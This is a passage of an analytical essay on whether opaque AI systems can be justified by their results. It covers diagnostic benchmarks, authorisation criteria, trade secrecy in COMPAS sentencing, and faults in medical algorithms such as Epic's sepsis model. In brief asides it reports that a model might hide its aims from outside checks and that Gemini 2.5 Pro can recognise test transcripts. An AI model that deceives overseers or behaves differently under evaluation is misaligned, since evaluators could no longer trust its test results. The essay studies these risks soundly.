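MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version that ordered fewer or less expensive tests still scored 81% on the difficult cases.

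If those figures held in a hospital, refusing to use the system would mean 47 more wrong or missing diagnoses for every 100 difficult patients. No readable point score could replace it, because the task requires interpreting free text and choosing the next question. A rule against opaque models would therefore greatly reduce accuracy in this case, unlike in Rudin's comparison of COMPAS with a short rule list.

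But the cases were simulations. The Gatekeeper answers from a finished file, whereas real patients forget symptoms, contradict themselves and sometimes have nothing wrong with them. The physicians also worked alone, without the specialists they could consult in a hospital. And the study measured diagnoses, so it cannot show whether patients would live longer. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system, but has given no start date. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which another model, OpenAI's o1, outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency department cases. The summary still recommends using such models only for second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive.

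### The open-box fallacy

A hospital could not decide from good results alone whether to start using MAI-DxO, or when to stop. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for such decisions. They accept that studying a model's internal workings can reveal faults, but they argue that it is a fallacy to make understanding those workings the deciding condition for using the model.

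Konrad and colleagues' main analogy is with surgeons, who can operate without anyone having a theory of their brains. A medical board examines a surgeon's knowledge, senior colleagues supervise her early work, and her licence covers a particular role. Once she is practising, the hospital monitors her results, injured patients can sue, and the board can revoke her licence. Her exams may test whether she knows how a disease works, but no examiner studies how her neurons produce each decision. Konrad and colleagues conclude that people who demand this kind of knowledge about AI are applying a new standard rather than a stricter version of the usual one.

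Konrad and colleagues partly acknowledge a limit to the analogy. A surgeon who can remove an appendix can almost certainly close the wound afterwards, but AI systems are good at some tasks and bad at others that look similar. In one experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex management problem, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct answer. They would therefore authorise a model only for a particular use in a particular place, with a named organisation responsible.

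Each authorised use must have six properties, each addressing a different way a system can go wrong. The table applies them to an invented case in which a hospital uses an opaque model at night to flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays.

| Property | Problem it deals with | The hospital's arrangements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited domain | Ability varies between similar tasks | Staff may use the model only on adult emergency patients, who account for 97% of the scans | 1 |
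| Independent checks | Developers' own evidence may be incomplete or biased | A radiologist reads every scan the next morning without seeing the model's answer | 1 |
| Monitoring | Performance can change after release | Nobody compares the radiologists' readings with the model's | 0 |
| Accountability | Someone must answer for harm | The head of radiology is responsible | 1 |
| Contestability | Affected people notice errors that evaluators miss | Patients learn that software read their scan and can ask for a second reading | 1 |
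| Revocation | New evidence should change whether the system stays in use | A written policy says what error rate would end its use, and who decides | 1 |

Konrad and colleagues score each property 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores. The hospital has five of the six properties, an average of 0.83, but its lowest score is 0, so it is not allowed to use the model. Neither a more accurate model nor a saliency map beside each scan would change this.

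The example shows why the rule does not use an average. The hospital has a policy for withdrawing the model if its error rate gets too high, but without monitoring, nobody would know if it did. Monitoring would take little work, because the hospital already has both sets of readings and only needs someone to compare them every month.

A score of 0 or 1 is crude, however. If the hospital compared ten scans a month, an assessor would have to decide whether that counted as monitoring, and a generous one could pass a weak arrangement. Konrad and colleagues want independent assessors who report their disagreements, and say that a pass only allows an institution to consider using a system.

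They also rate existing rules in several fields as high, medium or low on each property. Medicine rates well on limiting the domain, independent checks and accountability, but poorly on monitoring. Autonomous vehicles rate well on monitoring because American rules require companies to report certain crashes, but pedestrians have few ways to contest anything. Criminal justice rates low on four of the six properties. These ratings suggest that a court would find it harder than a hospital to justify an opaque tool by its results.

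Alignment researchers would object that a model might hide its real aims from every outside check. Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside the model is probably the most direct way to detect this, but they reply that detecting a problem does not give control over it. They cite a clinical model whose internal activity registered hazards far more often than its answers did. They explain why inspection is not enough by itself, but leave open whether an institution should also require it when a model is capable of such deception.

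### How much a clean record proves

If the case for using a system rests on its results, it can be no stronger than the tests that produced them. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and each case is independent. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. After 300 scans without a mistake, a tool could still be wrong on about 1% of scans.

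Fatal crashes are much rarer than diagnostic mistakes. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles they drive. A driverless fleet would therefore have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. A thousand cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take six years to cover that distance. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably have at least one fatal crash in that time, and a single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles.

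The fleet's software would also change many times in six years. If the company released a new version every month and counted only the miles driven on that version, the thousand cars would cover about 4.2 million miles before the count started again. With no fatal crashes in that distance, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 72 per 100 million miles, or 72 times the human rate.

Restarting the count of test miles after every software update would be too strict, because most updates leave most of a car's behaviour unchanged. How much the earlier miles still count depends on what the update changed. Engineers can compare two versions of ordinary code line by line, but retraining a neural network may alter millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters how the car's behaviour will change. Opacity therefore makes past test results less useful, which is a problem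 even for people who care only about results. Robotaxi companies can measure the rate of minor crashes much sooner than the rate of fatal ones, because minor crashes are more common, but a car that has fewer minor crashes will not necessarily have fewer fatal ones.

The 3/n formula also assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use. Miles driven in a dry city provide little evidence about driving in snow. For some language models, the assumption may fail because the model can recognise a test. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the model would correctly identify the test transcript about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

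### Faults that affect few patients

A large test can also miss a fault that is serious for a small group. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly identifies. Suppose a cancer detector has a sensitivity of 92%, except that a fault lowers it to 60% for 2% of the patients with cancer, perhaps those whom a hospital scanned on an older machine. The overall sensitivity is then:

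0.98 × 92% + 0.02 × 60% = 91.36%

The fault lowers the overall figure by less than two-thirds of a percentage point. In a trial with 1,000 cancer patients, chance alone typically moves the result by about 0.9 points in either direction, so nobody would notice. A trial would need roughly 11,000 cancer patients to have a good chance of detecting the drop in the overall figure. If hospitals used the detector on 10,000 people with cancer a year, 200 of them would belong to the affected group, and the detector would miss about 80 of these instead of the expected 16.

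Defenders of testing reply that researchers should report results for each group separately. The trial with 1,000 cancer patients would include about 20 from the affected group, and the detector would find about 12 of their cancers instead of 18 or 19. Twenty patients is a small sample, but so low a result would be very unlikely if the true sensitivity were 92%. Separate reporting can therefore reveal a fault that doesn't show in the overall figure, even if no one understands the model.

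Testing a model on separate groups of patients works only if someone thinks of the right group and has recorded who belongs to it. Researchers routinely record age and sex, but they may not record the age of the scanner. They also cannot test every combination, because 20 yes-or-no characteristics produce more than a million groups, most of them with no patients in the trial. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If researchers checked 100 groups for which the model worked equally well, using the usual 5% threshold, they would expect it to appear faulty in about five by chance. Knowing what a model responds to would help them choose which groups to check, so defenders of testing also have a reason to want some transparency.

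Supporters of this view also reply that measurement can continue after release. A product in hundreds of hospitals is soon used on more patients than any trial could enrol, including people from rare groups. Drug regulators also rely on this kind of monitoring, since some side effects are too rare to appear before approval. However, monitoring detects errors only after a delay. A hospital learns that the software missed a collapsed lung when a radiologist reads the scan the next morning, but it may not learn about a missed cancer for years. Some patients will also come to harm before there are enough cases to reveal the fault.

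Manufacturers rarely plan for this kind of monitoring. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. The documents for only 62 of them (9%) included a prospective study of the device's performance after release. Under the rule that the lowest score decides, hospitals should not be using most of the others unless they monitor the devices themselves.

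## The view that secrecy and weak accountability are the main danger

A third group, mostly legal scholars, thinks companies and agencies chose much of the opacity in courts, hospitals and vehicles. COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, is opaque because its owner will not publish the formula. Hospitals do not need a scientific advance to tell patients that software read their scans. These scholars argue that faults last because access to the systems is limited to people who have little reason to look for problems, and those who do have a reason are shut out.

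### Pasquale's one-way mirror

The law professor Frank Pasquale made the best-known version of this argument in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about search engines, finance and the scoring of people's reputations. The "black box" of the title is both a recording device, like the one in an aircraft, and a system whose workings are hidden. Pasquale argues that modern companies resemble both. They keep detailed records on individuals while the law protects their own methods from scrutiny, an arrangement he compares to a one-way mirror. Someone who cannot find out which record lowered their credit score cannot correct a mistake in it, and the company loses little by leaving the mistake in place.

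In finance, Pasquale finds complexity combined with secrecy and with laws that threaten whistle-blowers. He does not regard the complexity as inevitable. A firm that benefits from being hard to understand has no reason to simplify. However, he doesn't want companies to publish everything. Disclosure can vary in depth, scope and timing. For example, a carmaker might give a regulator its complete crash logs within days and publish a summary a year later.

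His evidence comes mainly from search and finance, and how well his argument applies to other fields depends on whose interests the secrecy serves. The economist Diane Coyle points out in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that a doctor and a patient both want an accurate diagnosis. A hospital therefore has some reason of its own to look for faults in its diagnostic software. A court has less reason to look for inflated risk scores, because the defendants they harm have little influence and cannot move their case to another court.

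### What Eric Loomis could not see

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which rated him high risk on all three of the tool's scales. The judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when ruling out probation. The sentences totalled eleven years, six of them in prison.

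Loomis appealed, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided the case in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He had seen his scores, shown as three bars on a scale of one to ten, and a list of 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including one that gave his number of previous arrests as 12. But neither he, the prosecution nor the judge knew how COMPAS weighed the answers or turned them into scores, because its developer, Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret. The two sides even disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis contended that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it compared each person with others of the same sex.

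Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, partly because he could not check their accuracy. He relied on earlier cases in which judges had sentenced people using reports that the defence never saw. The court thought his situation was different because he and the judge had the same report, he could correct any wrong answers, and he could use other evidence to argue that the scores were too high.

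That reasoning covers errors in the inputs but not in the calculation. If the report had listed 12 arrests when there were only 10, Loomis could have corrected the number, but he could not have shown whether the correction mattered. If the program had applied the wrong formula, as the Dutch probation tool did, the scores could have been wrong even if every answer was right.

The court did restrict what judges may do with COMPAS. They may use it to pick out low-risk offenders for alternatives to prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and to set the conditions. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must warn the judge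 that:

- the developer has used trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change;
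- the tool was meant for prison and probation staff making decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Warnings may do little. Loomis's report stated that the scores were not intended to determine whether an offender went to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor still urged the judge to consider them when sentencing him. A judge who is warned about possible racial bias, but not told how large it is or which defendants it affects, is also left unsure what to do.

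The case is weak evidence that secrecy changed a sentence, though. The trial judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer accepted that there would have been no challenge if the judge had never mentioned it. The case is better evidence of weak oversight. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet the majority had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

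### Trade secrets in criminal trials

Courts have accepted similar claims about evidence of guilt. Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, describes a Pennsylvania defendant who faced the death penalty but could not examine the source code of the forensic software that produced the critical evidence. In a California case, the defence could not get access even under a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and how they may use it. Courts in New York, Ohio and Washington have also refused defence requests for forensic source code, according to ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*.

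These refusals rest on a rule of evidence called the trade secret privilege, which lets the owner of a secret withhold it from a court case. At least 21 states have written it into their rules. Wexler argues that the privilege should not apply in criminal cases, because companies can claim it too broadly and defendants may have to show why they need information they have never seen. She thinks protective orders are enough to protect trade secrets, since courts already use them for sensitive material like witnesses' medical records. After she posted a draft of her article in 2017, the developer of the software used in *Chubbs*, one of the cases she discusses, began offering defence experts limited access to its code under protective orders. This undermines the claim that any access would ruin the developer's business.

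Companies suing each other often get more access to AI systems than criminal defendants do. *Elevating Corporate Profits Over Individual Liberty* compares criminal cases with patent disputes, in which courts have generally limited claims of trade secrecy. If a rival company can inspect an AI system to check for patent infringement, it is hard to see why someone facing prison should have a weaker right to inspect it.

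Ending vendors' privilege would leave another kind of secrecy in place. *Law Enforcement Privilege* examines a doctrine that lets police and prosecutors use the results of secret investigative methods without telling the defence how those methods work. Police and prosecutors themselves want this secrecy, so changing their contracts with suppliers would not help.

People affected by a system can sometimes find signs of a fault without knowing the system's formula. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reports that Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was refused parole partly because of a high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. He compared forms with other prisoners and noticed that some who had been violent within the past two years had low scores, and that their evaluators had answered "no" to a question. One question on the form asks directly for the evaluator's opinion. Rodríguez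 could see that evaluators answered inconsistently, but without the formula's weights he could not calculate how much a single answer had raised his score.

### Why publishing the code is not enough

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing source code, the obvious remedy for secrecy, is often neither sufficient nor necessary for holding a system to account.

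Publishing a program's code is not enough to make it accountable, because most people cannot read code, and even experts find it hard to predict from the code alone what a program will do. With machine learning, the code may show only the training method, while the rule that decides cases is in the learned parameters. A defendant also cannot tell whether the published program produced the score. If a program makes random choices, an official could run it repeatedly until it gave the desired answer. If the program changes after each decision, the published version may be out of date before anyone has read it.

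Kroll and colleagues also think outsiders can check some important things without seeing the code. They focus on procedural regularity, which means an agency sets its rule before it knows whom the rule will affect and then applies the same rule to everyone. Two tools from cryptography can show that an agency has done this.

The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The agency takes its rule m and a long random number r, and publishes c = H(m, r). H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same string. c reveals nothing useful about the rule, but the agency can no longer change the rule unnoticed. An inspector who later receives m and r can recompute c and check it against the published value.

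The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. For each defendant, the agency would prove that applying the rule in the envelope to the person's answers produces their score. With such a proof, Loomis could have confirmed that COMPAS scored him with the same formula as everyone else, without Northpointe disclosing the formula.

He still would not have known whether the formula was a good one. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy. A tool can consistently predict the wrong thing, so these proofs would detect tampering and favouritism but not a bad proxy. Kroll and colleagues also describe techniques for limiting discrimination, but Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of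 bias often lie in society rather than in the code.

To detect a bad proxy, outsiders need to know the objective, preferably before the system goes into use. Coyle's example is the algorithm that graded British pupils when exams were cancelled during the pandemic. It put most weight on matching each school's past results, so it marked down the best pupils at schools that usually did poorly. The aim was to prevent grade inflation, but the government had not said so beforehand. Coyle thinks that if it had, statisticians might have warned of the consequences.

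Coyle doubts that governments will readily disclose their objectives, because political compromises often depend on keeping those objectives vague. For example, people who disagree about whether prison is for punishment or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. But someone has to give an algorithm a precise target, and a programmer will choose it if politicians won't.

### What computer security learned about secrecy

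Computer security engineers have long argued about secrecy. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what AI developers could learn from them. "Security by obscurity" means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military codes, proposed the opposite principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy obtains its design.

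Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a design can make an attack harder, because the attacker must first work out how the system operates. But any flaw in the design exists whether or not anyone has published it. Secrecy keeps out researchers who would report the flaw, and it may give the owner false confidence. When the US standards agency chooses a new encryption method, it therefore requires a complete public description of each candidate and invites everyone to try to break it. Many companies also pay outsiders who report flaws.

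Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the owner first and the public later, to allow time for a repair. A hospital that discovered a fault in a vendor's scan reader could do the same, although it would also have to protect patients in the meantime. Publishing a system's code makes the system safer only if competent people read the code and the owner fixes the flaws they find.

The history of "anonymous" data shows how this can work. Companies and public bodies once released customer and population records with the names removed, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Researchers then identified people in several such datasets and published their methods, revealing a problem that the companies' private assurances had not. Organisations became more cautious, and other researchers developed techniques whose protection they could measure.

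Parts of the lesson do not carry over to AI. An encryption program is separate from the messages it protects, so its owner can publish the program without revealing the messages. A medical model's behaviour depends on its training data, and publishing that data could expose patients' records. Deciding whom to tell about a flaw is also harder. If a model reveals pieces of its training data, the interests of the developer, the data's owners and the people described in it may conflict. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but retraining a neural network to remove one flaw may introduce others.

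Another problem is that publishing the measure an AI system uses can make that measure less useful, because people start to aim at it. Hall and colleagues could find no good parallel for this in security, where publishing an encryption method does not make it worse at encrypting.

### What the law makes companies disclose

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious disclosure law in these fields, but its main duties have not yet taken effect. The Act classes many systems used in policing, courts and medicine as high-risk. Their makers will have to write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give users instructions that state how accurate the system is and where it may fail, and monitor it after release. People affected by some decisions will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role. Many high-risk systems will have to be listed in an EU database, although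 law enforcement systems will go into a section closed to the public.

These duties were due to apply to standalone systems, such as risk scores, from August 2026. An amendment adopted that summer moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties stayed the same, and that a separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system started in August 2026. Cars largely fall outside the high-risk duties because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment only delayed them.

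The United States has no equivalent, and its narrower rules have been loosening. A federal health rule published in January 2024 required makers of certified electronic health-record software to give hospital staff, but not patients, 31 items of information about each predictive model they supplied, including its purpose, training data and performance in outside tests. The requirement took effect in January 2025, and that December the health department proposed abolishing it.

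Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. In June 2025 it extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, and stopped requiring reports of some minor driver-assistance crashes. The agency publishes the reports, but it has let companies ask to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. Outsiders can therefore count the crashes but may be unable to tell whether a particular software update caused them.

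Rules for American courts vary by state. The *Loomis* warnings apply only in Wisconsin. Idaho passed a stricter law in 2019 for the risk tools that judges use before trial. The law opens the records used to build and validate a tool to public inspection, lets defendants review the calculation of their own scores, and stops developers from using trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case.

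### Gaming and the incentive to build

The first objection to disclosure is that people will game the system, and Kroll and colleagues take it seriously. If tax cheats knew which entries on a return triggered an audit, they would change those entries and go on cheating, so the entries help auditors catch cheats only while they are secret.

How serious a problem gaming is depends on what a person would have to do to change the result. Kroll and colleagues note that a measure is easier to game when it is easy to alter and only loosely connected to what the institution wants to know. A defendant cannot change their age or erase a conviction, so publishing a formula that uses these facts gives them little to exploit. If the formula also counts missed court dates, defendants can improve their scores by turning up, which is what the court wants. A questionnaire about attitudes or friends is easier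 to game, because a defendant who knew the best answers could give them. Similarly, a hospital could be tempted to record certain diagnoses more often if an insurer's model sets higher payments for them.

Developers can game a system too. A carmaker that knows the exact route of a safety test can tune its software for that route. This is a good reason to keep test cases secret from the carmaker, but it doesn't justify hiding the car's design or crash record from the regulator.

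The second objection is that companies will not spend money on a tool that competitors can copy. Full publication could well make a simple scoring formula unprofitable. Giving access to a defence expert or a regulator is much less of a threat, since neither is allowed to pass the secret on. Ram, in *Innovating Criminal Justice*, argues that secrecy is unnecessary for producing good criminal justice tools. A charitable foundation funded the development of the Public Safety Assessment, whose formula is public. Hall and colleagues add that software companies made the same objection to openness in security, and that greater openness does not appear to have crippled their industry. These examples are encouraging but not conclusive for medical AI, where collecting data and running trials can cost far more than writing the code. If sales did not cover those costs, a public funder would have to.

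## Healthcare: which faults stayed hidden and what exposed them

Researchers who study medical algorithms have sometimes had better access than Eric Loomis and the judges who heard his appeal, who never learned how COMPAS turned his answers into scores. A hospital holds a commercial system's scores alongside its patients' later diagnoses and test results. When it shares both, outsiders can check the scores even if the vendor keeps the formula secret. The best evidence about faults in medical AI comes from hospitals that shared these records. Outsiders have seen much less of insurers' records, so most reported faults in insurers' software are still only alleged.

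### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

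Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital, where software automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile and prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The researchers obtained scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, and linked them to the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims.

If the software measured medical need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. To estimate how much this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it,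 repeating the swap until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the training target, which was the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. American healthcare spends about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Someone who skips appointments because the clinic is too far away incurs no costs, and so gets a low score.

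The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally accurately for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Comparing predicted with actual costs in a validation study would therefore have revealed no problem.

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

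| Training target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the algorithm to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group, but made its cost predictions somewhat worse. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost, with the same inputs and training method, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

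The stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, and by that standard, software that predicted cost was misaligned. Predicting cost was an understandable choice, since the programmes exist partly to save money, and the software could have suited a health system that cared only about spending.

An interpretable model would probably not have exposed the fault by itself. A readable formula would have listed diagnoses, medications and past costs, all of which look like sensible signs of need. It was more informative to know that the score predicted cost, and the industry already knew this. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten such algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Outsiders lacked scores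 joined to health records, which would have shown how much the choice of target mattered.

The doctors who used the scores did not make up for the fault either. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

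The bias lasted at least six years, since it was already present in the 2013 scores and the study appeared in October 2019. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. They did not name the software, and eight large insurers declined to comment, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Journalists soon identified the software as Impact Pro, a product of Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

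### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A model trained on the right target can still learn a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. They then tested the networks on X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana. No hospital used these research models on patients.

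They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The network trained on both hospitals' data scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The explanation begins with how common pneumonia was. It appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai patient a high score and every NIH patient a low one. If someone picks a patient with pneumonia and a patient without it at random from the combined data, then:

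- in about 73% of pairs, the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, so the program ranks them correctly;
- in about 25%, both come from the same hospital, so the program is right half the time;
- in about 2%, it ranks them the wrong way round.

That gives an AUC of 0.73 + 0.125, or about 0.86, for a program that cannot detect pneumonia. When Zech and colleagues tried this on their test data, they got 0.861.

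Their networks could certainly have learned to identify the hospital from an X-ray, since a network they trained to do this was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Saliency maps showed that it relied partly on the markers that label the patient's left or right side, though many other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the researchers built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. When both halves had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did on new X-rays from the two training hospitals. When one half had about ten times the rate of the other, the network's results improved on X-rays from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

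The usual test set hid this shortcut because it came from the same hospitals as the training data, so the shortcut worked there too. No readable model could have replaced the network, and a saliency map helps only if the viewer understands what the highlighted region means. Other researchers have directly tested whether doctors notice a faulty model when they see such a map. A simpler check, scoring the network on one hospital at a time, would have been enough to raise suspicion. The jointly trained network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as networks trained at each hospital alone, so most of its apparent advantage came from telling the two hospitals apart.

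The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain than the existence of the shortcut. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the true AUC there could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. In two of the five comparisons, performance at an outside hospital was not clearly worse.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model on patients at hundreds of sites. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a company whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released the model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a high score triggers an alert.

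Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the study found 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It still raised alerts for 6,971 patients, about eight for every case of sepsis it caught. Of the patients with sepsis it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. If those are the patients an alert could have helped most, there was one for every 38 patients flagged.

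The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each case's onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said the model predicted sepsis "that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

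Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but argued that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs in other outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some hospitals could therefore attain Epic's figures, but each had to test the model on its own patients to find out whether it was one of them.

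Secrecy, more than complexity, kept outsiders from examining the first version of the model. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and converts the total into a risk, and people can follow such a model if they have the weights. Antibiotic orders were among the inputs, and a doctor who saw them in a published formula might well have asked why a tool meant to give early warning used a sign that treatment was already starting. The formula would not have revealed how many patients the model missed, because finding that out required comparing its alerts with what happened to the patients.

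### Whether the revised model is better

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many decision trees and are much harder to interpret than a weighted sum. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital system can adjust it using data from its own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better in all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time its figures were close to the independent results.

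A less readable model therefore outperformed the more readable one it replaced. This is weaker evidence against Rudin than it appears, because Epic also changed the target, the inputs and the local training. Nobody has reported whether a logistic regression with the same improvements would have done as well.

The new version still raises many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. The 60% excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the score that early. These patients made up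 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so the model flagged about 42% of all sepsis patients there in advance.

Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, tested the new version for almost six months in 2024 without showing clinicians its scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of sepsis cases among the 198,494 visits ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94.

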